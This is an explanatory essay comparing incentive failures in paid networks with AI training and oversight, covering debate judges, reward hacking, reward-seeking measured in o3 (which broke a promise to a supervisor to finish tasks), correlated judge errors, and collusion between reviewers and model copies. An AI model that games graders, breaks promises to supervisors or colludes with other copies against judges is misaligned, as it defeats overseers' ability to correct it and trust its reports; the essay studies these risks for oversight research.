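The researchers took 620 cases from very difficult multiple-choice tests. In each case, one consultant started with the right answer and the other with a wrong one. The researchers tested two pairs of consultants and two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table shows average accuracy.

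| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Consultants argue separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always accept the better consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Choosing between the consultants' answers at random would be right half of the time, so debate gave these judges almost no ability to tell which consultant was right. This fits Kenton and colleagues' findings for unskilled judges. Disagreement resolution did better on average, but with GPT-4o and Claude it did worse than having the consultants argue separately. Overall, it also did slightly worse than always trusting the better consultant, though a judge would need some ground truth to know which consultant was better.

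The higher accuracy is weak evidence of the judge's ability. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of those answers must have been wrong. When the consultants agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", a judge that can't solve the problem can't use disagreement to detect the error. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the consultants are honest. A consultant that wanted to mislead the judge would only have to persuade the other consultant or collude with it.

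### What a second contributor adds

Debate and disagreement resolution use a second contributor to expose errors, while consultancy and weak-to-strong training leave that job to the judge or the student. A second contributor can reduce how much the judge has to check. In an example adapted from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, an organiser has to check a conference schedule against 20 requirements, one of which it breaks. Checking at random, the organiser needs 19 checks for a 95% chance of finding the broken requirement, but only one if a rival scheduler points to it.

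Truebit and Verde use the same principle when they narrow a dispute between providers to a single step. In the original debate proposal (Irving et al., 2018), the judge also had to rule on only one part of the argument, but in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judges read the whole transcript.

Verde's referee can always settle the dispute by recomputing the step, but a debate judge may narrow a disagreement to one step of a proof and still not know who is right. Verified quotations make some debates more like Verde, because software can confirm that a passage exists, but the judge still has to decide what the passage means.

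Debate has an advantage over Verde, which catches an error only when providers' results differ. Debate assigns one model to attack each answer, even if both models would have chosen the same answer. But if neither debater detects an error, the attack is unlikely to reveal it, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Judging research proposals

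Some disagreements have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Groups of four researchers scored them from one to five, first working alone, then revising their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

Baig and colleagues kept only scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated how often another expert would agree with the labels by comparing them with scores from researchers who had not been in the same discussion. The estimate was 77%, or 83% for the 50 pairs in which one such researcher had scored both proposals.

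The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs typically gives a score within about 5 percentage points of 50%, so 60% is only weak evidence of skill. Almost all the other models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, getting 69% right. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models pay too much attention to how directly a proposal answers its question. Directness is much easier to judge than whether the research would work, so the models may be using it as a substitute.

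The human figure should also be interpreted with caution. Before the discussions and the filtering, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53%, so the benchmark contains comparisons on which experts are unusually likely to agree. A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. The labels also record which projects experts preferred, not which would have succeeded. When a model disagrees with the labels, the model may have judged poorly or the experts may have missed something, and nobody can tell which until someone carries out the research.

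## How far lessons from paid networks apply to training AI

The records of paid networks are useful for AI oversight only if similar causes operate in both. The argument from one to the other runs as follows:

1. Contributors adapt to whatever earns a high score.
2. Judges who earn more by agreeing with one another drift away from judging quality.
3. Both problems get worse when nobody has the ground truth.
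4. AI oversight has the same features: contributors rewarded for their scores, judges compared with other judges, and work with no answer key.
5. AI oversight will therefore fail in similar ways.

### How training responds to a score

Miners on the shopping subnet submitted stored answers because those answers earned rewards. Similarly, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely hard-code test cases, train on the test set and play down problems to score well. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a deliberate flaw, such as a way to tamper with the reward. Models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes rewarded behaviour more common, often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

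A sceptic can object that a miner wants money and plans how to get it, while a model in training only repeats what has worked. The objection has some force. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training strengthens a behaviour in proportion to

how often the behaviour occurs × how much better than average it scores.

Equations of this kind, with one constant fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. If two tricks each score one point more than the alternative, but one appears in 1% of a model's outputs and the other in half of them, the formula gives the rarer trick about a twenty-fifth of the push.

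Training can even make a rare but useful behaviour rarer. In experiments for *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models had to decide when to switch from a key, which usually worked, to a hammer. When the switch made up one in 23 decisions in the text they first learned from, the models learned to use it in 9 of 10 runs. When it was rarer, RL cut the models' already small probability of switching by between a quarter and a half. A miner who reads about an exploit can adopt it the same day, but a model may never try it during training.

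Training can also spread behaviour that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a simple learner whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. A second trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. A miner would drop a habit that costs money and earns nothing, but training may keep such a habit as long as it is correlated with something that scores well.

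Contributors therefore adapt in both paid networks and AI training, but in different ways. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) treats a training loop and a customer who rehires a successful agent as the same kind of selection, because each keeps or drops an agent based on what it does. This describes which behaviours survive, but leaves open whether the surviving model has come to aim at the reward itself.

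### Whether a model comes to aim at the grade

A miner who hears of a new scoring rule changes strategy at once, while a habit formed by past rewards should persist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure reward-seeking, defined as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

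The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

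Researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
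|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise nearly as often before it saw any of the documents. The documents therefore had their main effect when they made honesty seem advantageous, much as a new scoring rule might change a miner's behaviour.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between users, company leaders and EU law changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, belief about the grader shifted coding style by 33 percentage points before that training and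 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. The method identified the right party in most tests, but the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three tests out of four. The method may therefore make some models look more inclined to please the grader than they were trained to be.

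The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on one model, but it is a reason not to assume that training always produces reward-seeking.

Variety in training may explain some of the difference. If a model trains in 100 environments, each with its own loophole, a trick that works in one earns a reward in 1% of the training, while working out what the grader checks can earn a reward in all of it. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework that separates the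 pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* still says it is far from certain that models with such motives will arise, partly because developers can change how they present flawed tasks during training. The o3 results make it reasonable to expect some trained models to respond to a scoring rule as paid agents do. They don't show how common such models are among those that have also had safety training.

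### Agreement and missing ground truth

The evidence that paying judges for agreement pulls them away from quality is mostly indirect. Bittensor's records show that validators could profit by copying each other's weights, but nobody has compared validators' scores with true quality over time. In the peer betting experiment by Baillon and colleagues, payments based on other people's answers made participants work harder. It is safer to say that judges paid for agreement can drift away from quality when they have an easier way to agree, such as a signal that takes little effort to check.

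AI judges also differ from validators because developers usually don't pay them. A grading model with fixed weights gains nothing by copying. But developers can recreate the pressure to agree if they choose or train judges by how well they match other labels. Suppose a developer compares 20 candidate judges and keeps the one that best matches a panel of raters who favour confident answers. That judge will probably favour confident answers too, even though it was never rewarded for agreeing with the panel.

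The strongest evidence against needing ground truth comes from Qiu and colleagues, who obtained useful scores from a weak expert without it, but even they recommend using known answers to choose the expert. In the Proof of Quality simulations, a few reference answers were enough to show that agreement was a misleading signal. Missing ground truth is therefore most harmful when it is missing for every comparable task, not just for the piece under review.

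### Mistakes that models share

Judges in a paid network can come from different backgrounds, but AI judges have often learned from much the same text as one another and as the contributor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that this similarity weakens one model's oversight of another.

Judges with the same average accuracy can catch very different numbers of a contributor's errors. Suppose a contributor answers 1,000 questions, 100 of them wrongly, and a judge rules correctly on 80% of the answers. If the judge's 200 mistakes are spread evenly across the answers, it catches 80 of the wrong ones. If 80 of its mistakes fall on the wrong answers, it catches only 20, with the same overall accuracy. A developer who wants to use a judge should therefore measure how often it misses the errors of the particular contributor it will grade.

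Adding more judges helps surprisingly little if their errors are correlated. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (n - 1) × r),

where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The 2026 study in which seven AI judges supplied about as much evidence as two would imply a correlation of about 0.42. At that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only 2.4 independent ones.

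People share misconceptions too, as the rolling-circle puzzle shows, so human judges also make correlated errors. But copies of a model can share nearly all of their misconceptions. If the judge and the contributor are copies of the same model, the judge's opinion may add almost nothing on the questions the contributor got wrong.

### What holds a collusive bargain together

Judges can also collude to give wrong scores. At large computer science conferences, some reviewers advertise online for strangers who will ask to review their papers and trade inflated scores with them. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (Xing and Brian, 2026) models how such bargains form and why they might hold.

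Suppose Ana and Ben, who have never met, review each other's papers. An inflated review is worth $100 to the person who receives it and costs the reviewer $40 in effort and risk of punishment. The table shows Ana's gain or loss.

| | Ben inflates his review | Ben reviews honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana inflates her review | $60 | -$40 |
| Ana reviews honestly | $100 | $0 |

Ana is $40 better off if she reviews honestly, whatever Ben does. Raising the value of a good review to $1,000 doesn't change this, because Ben decides whether she gets one. Ben faces the same choice, so in a single round each expects the other to break the bargain. Neither has a reason to ask for the other's paper or to look for a partner to collude with.

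Xing and Brian observe that people advertise for partners anyway, so something must enforce the bargains. Authors see the reviews of their own papers, major conferences have deadlines every few months, and online groups remember who kept a promise. If breaking a promise ends a partnership, inflating a review pays when

chance that the partnership continues ≥ cost of the favour / value of the favour.

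This simple version leaves out impatience and the cost of bidding for a paper. In the example, the chance must be at least 40%. If a chatbot cuts the cost of writing a convincing review to $10, a 10% chance is enough.

Assigning reviewers partly at random weakens this enforcement. When Ben doesn't receive Ana's paper, she can't tell whether he was unlucky or never asked for it. In Xing and Brian's simulations, the most elaborate attack got a colluder assigned to the partner's paper 67% of the time, and random assignment reduced this to 31%. At 67%, colluders could end a partnership after three to five misses in a row, which would deter cheating without punishing bad luck too often. At 31%, no cutoff would work, because they would have to tolerate at least seven misses to avoid punishing bad luck too often, but tolerating more than five would make cheating worthwhile.

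The exact thresholds depend on payoffs that Xing and Brian had to assume, because no conference publishes the relevant data. The conditions are easier to apply elsewhere. Bittensor eventually reveals validators' weights, pays out many times a day, and gives large validators a reason to keep the same identity. Those conditions would help validators enforce a bargain, but they don't show that one exists.

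### Bargains between copies of one model

Copies of a model may not need reputations or repeated dealings to collude. Suppose Ana and Ben are copies with the same instructions, and Ana expects Ben's choice to match hers 90% of the time. If she takes her own choice as evidence of his, she expects to gain $50 by inflating her review (0.9 × $100 - $40) and $10 by reviewing honestly (0.1 × $100). With these payoffs, inflating looks better to her whenever she expects their choices to match more than 70% of the time.

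Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. On one view, Ana should still save the $40 because her choice doesn't cause Ben's. Which way a model reasons is an empirical question and may depend on its training.

Copies might also want the same result. If both want a piece of code to pass review, approving it isn't a favour that needs repayment, so neither is tempted to break the bargain, as selfish strangers might be.

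A developer can create or remove the incentive to collude through the training reward. If the developer rewards the pair for its combined payoff, two inflated reviews earn $120 and two honest ones earn nothing, so training favours collusion. If the developer rewards each copy separately and compares its attempts against the same partner, an honest review earns $40 more than an inflated one, so training discourages collusion. Experiments with copies would have to test how well this simple calculation describes real models.

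### What a laboratory can control

An AI laboratory controls its participants far more closely than an open network does.

| Measure | What it helps to prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix each participant's identity | One participant posing as many | Separate models can share mistakes |
| Run a contributor again on the same task | Mistaking a lucky answer for a reliable one | A consistent error returns every time |
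| Limit communication | Private deals and shared scores | Copies can make the same choice without a message |
| Inspect the model's internal activity | Reliance on the model's own account of its reasons | A monitor may miss reasoning that it doesn't recognise |

Rerunning a contributor is especially useful when the laboratory changes one condition at a time, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about the grader. Nobody can give two identical copies of a human miner opposite beliefs and compare what they do. Another advantage, described in the technical report on Beam, is that Beam's developers could predict which habits RL would strengthen. They then changed rewards and filtered data to suppress unwanted ones, such as needless formatting.

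Inspecting a model's internal activity can reveal motives that its written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that found signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. These findings are stronger evidence of motive than a payment ledger, but they don't show that a monitor would catch every case.

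AI developers also lack some of the safeguards that paid networks have. A large penalty for failing a spot check deters only a judge with something to lose, and a model has no stake to forfeit. Developers can lower the model's reward during training, but after training a penalty deters the model only if it cares about being retrained or withdrawn.

When a subnet has a bad scoring rule, miners can leave and investors can sell its token, which gives the owner at least a rough warning that something is wrong. A model can't leave its training in the same way. Customers can stop using a deployed model, but they may do so too late to correct its training.

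When participants in a paid network have different owners, one owner may profit by exposing another's mistake. A laboratory that owns both the contributor and the judge can assign a model to look for errors, but the laboratory may also want its product to pass. Outside evaluators with access to the work could restore some independence.

### Failures that better incentives cannot fix

Paid networks are most like AI training when judges could grade the work properly but have a reason not to. Most of the clearest failures recorded in these networks, including weight copying, are of this kind, and spot checks or better payment rules can help.

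Scalable oversight is meant for a harder case, in which the judge tries honestly but still can't recognise good work. Networks provide much less evidence about this case, partly because their records seldom show which work was good. Ability failures could therefore be more common in networks than the few documented cases suggest.

On tasks with known answers, a laboratory can first give judges more time, computing power or pay, and then give them the evidence they lacked. If neither step improves their accuracy, lack of ability becomes the more likely explanation for their errors.

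Weak judges and reward-seeking contributors are more dangerous together than either is alone. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aims whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Suppose a judge catches every flawed answer to easy questions but only half of the flawed answers to hard ones. Both models have reason to answer the easy questions well. On the hard ones, the reward-seeking model can win approval with flawed answers, and further training would reinforce the flaws that the judge misses. A laboratory that tested both models only on easy questions would see no difference.
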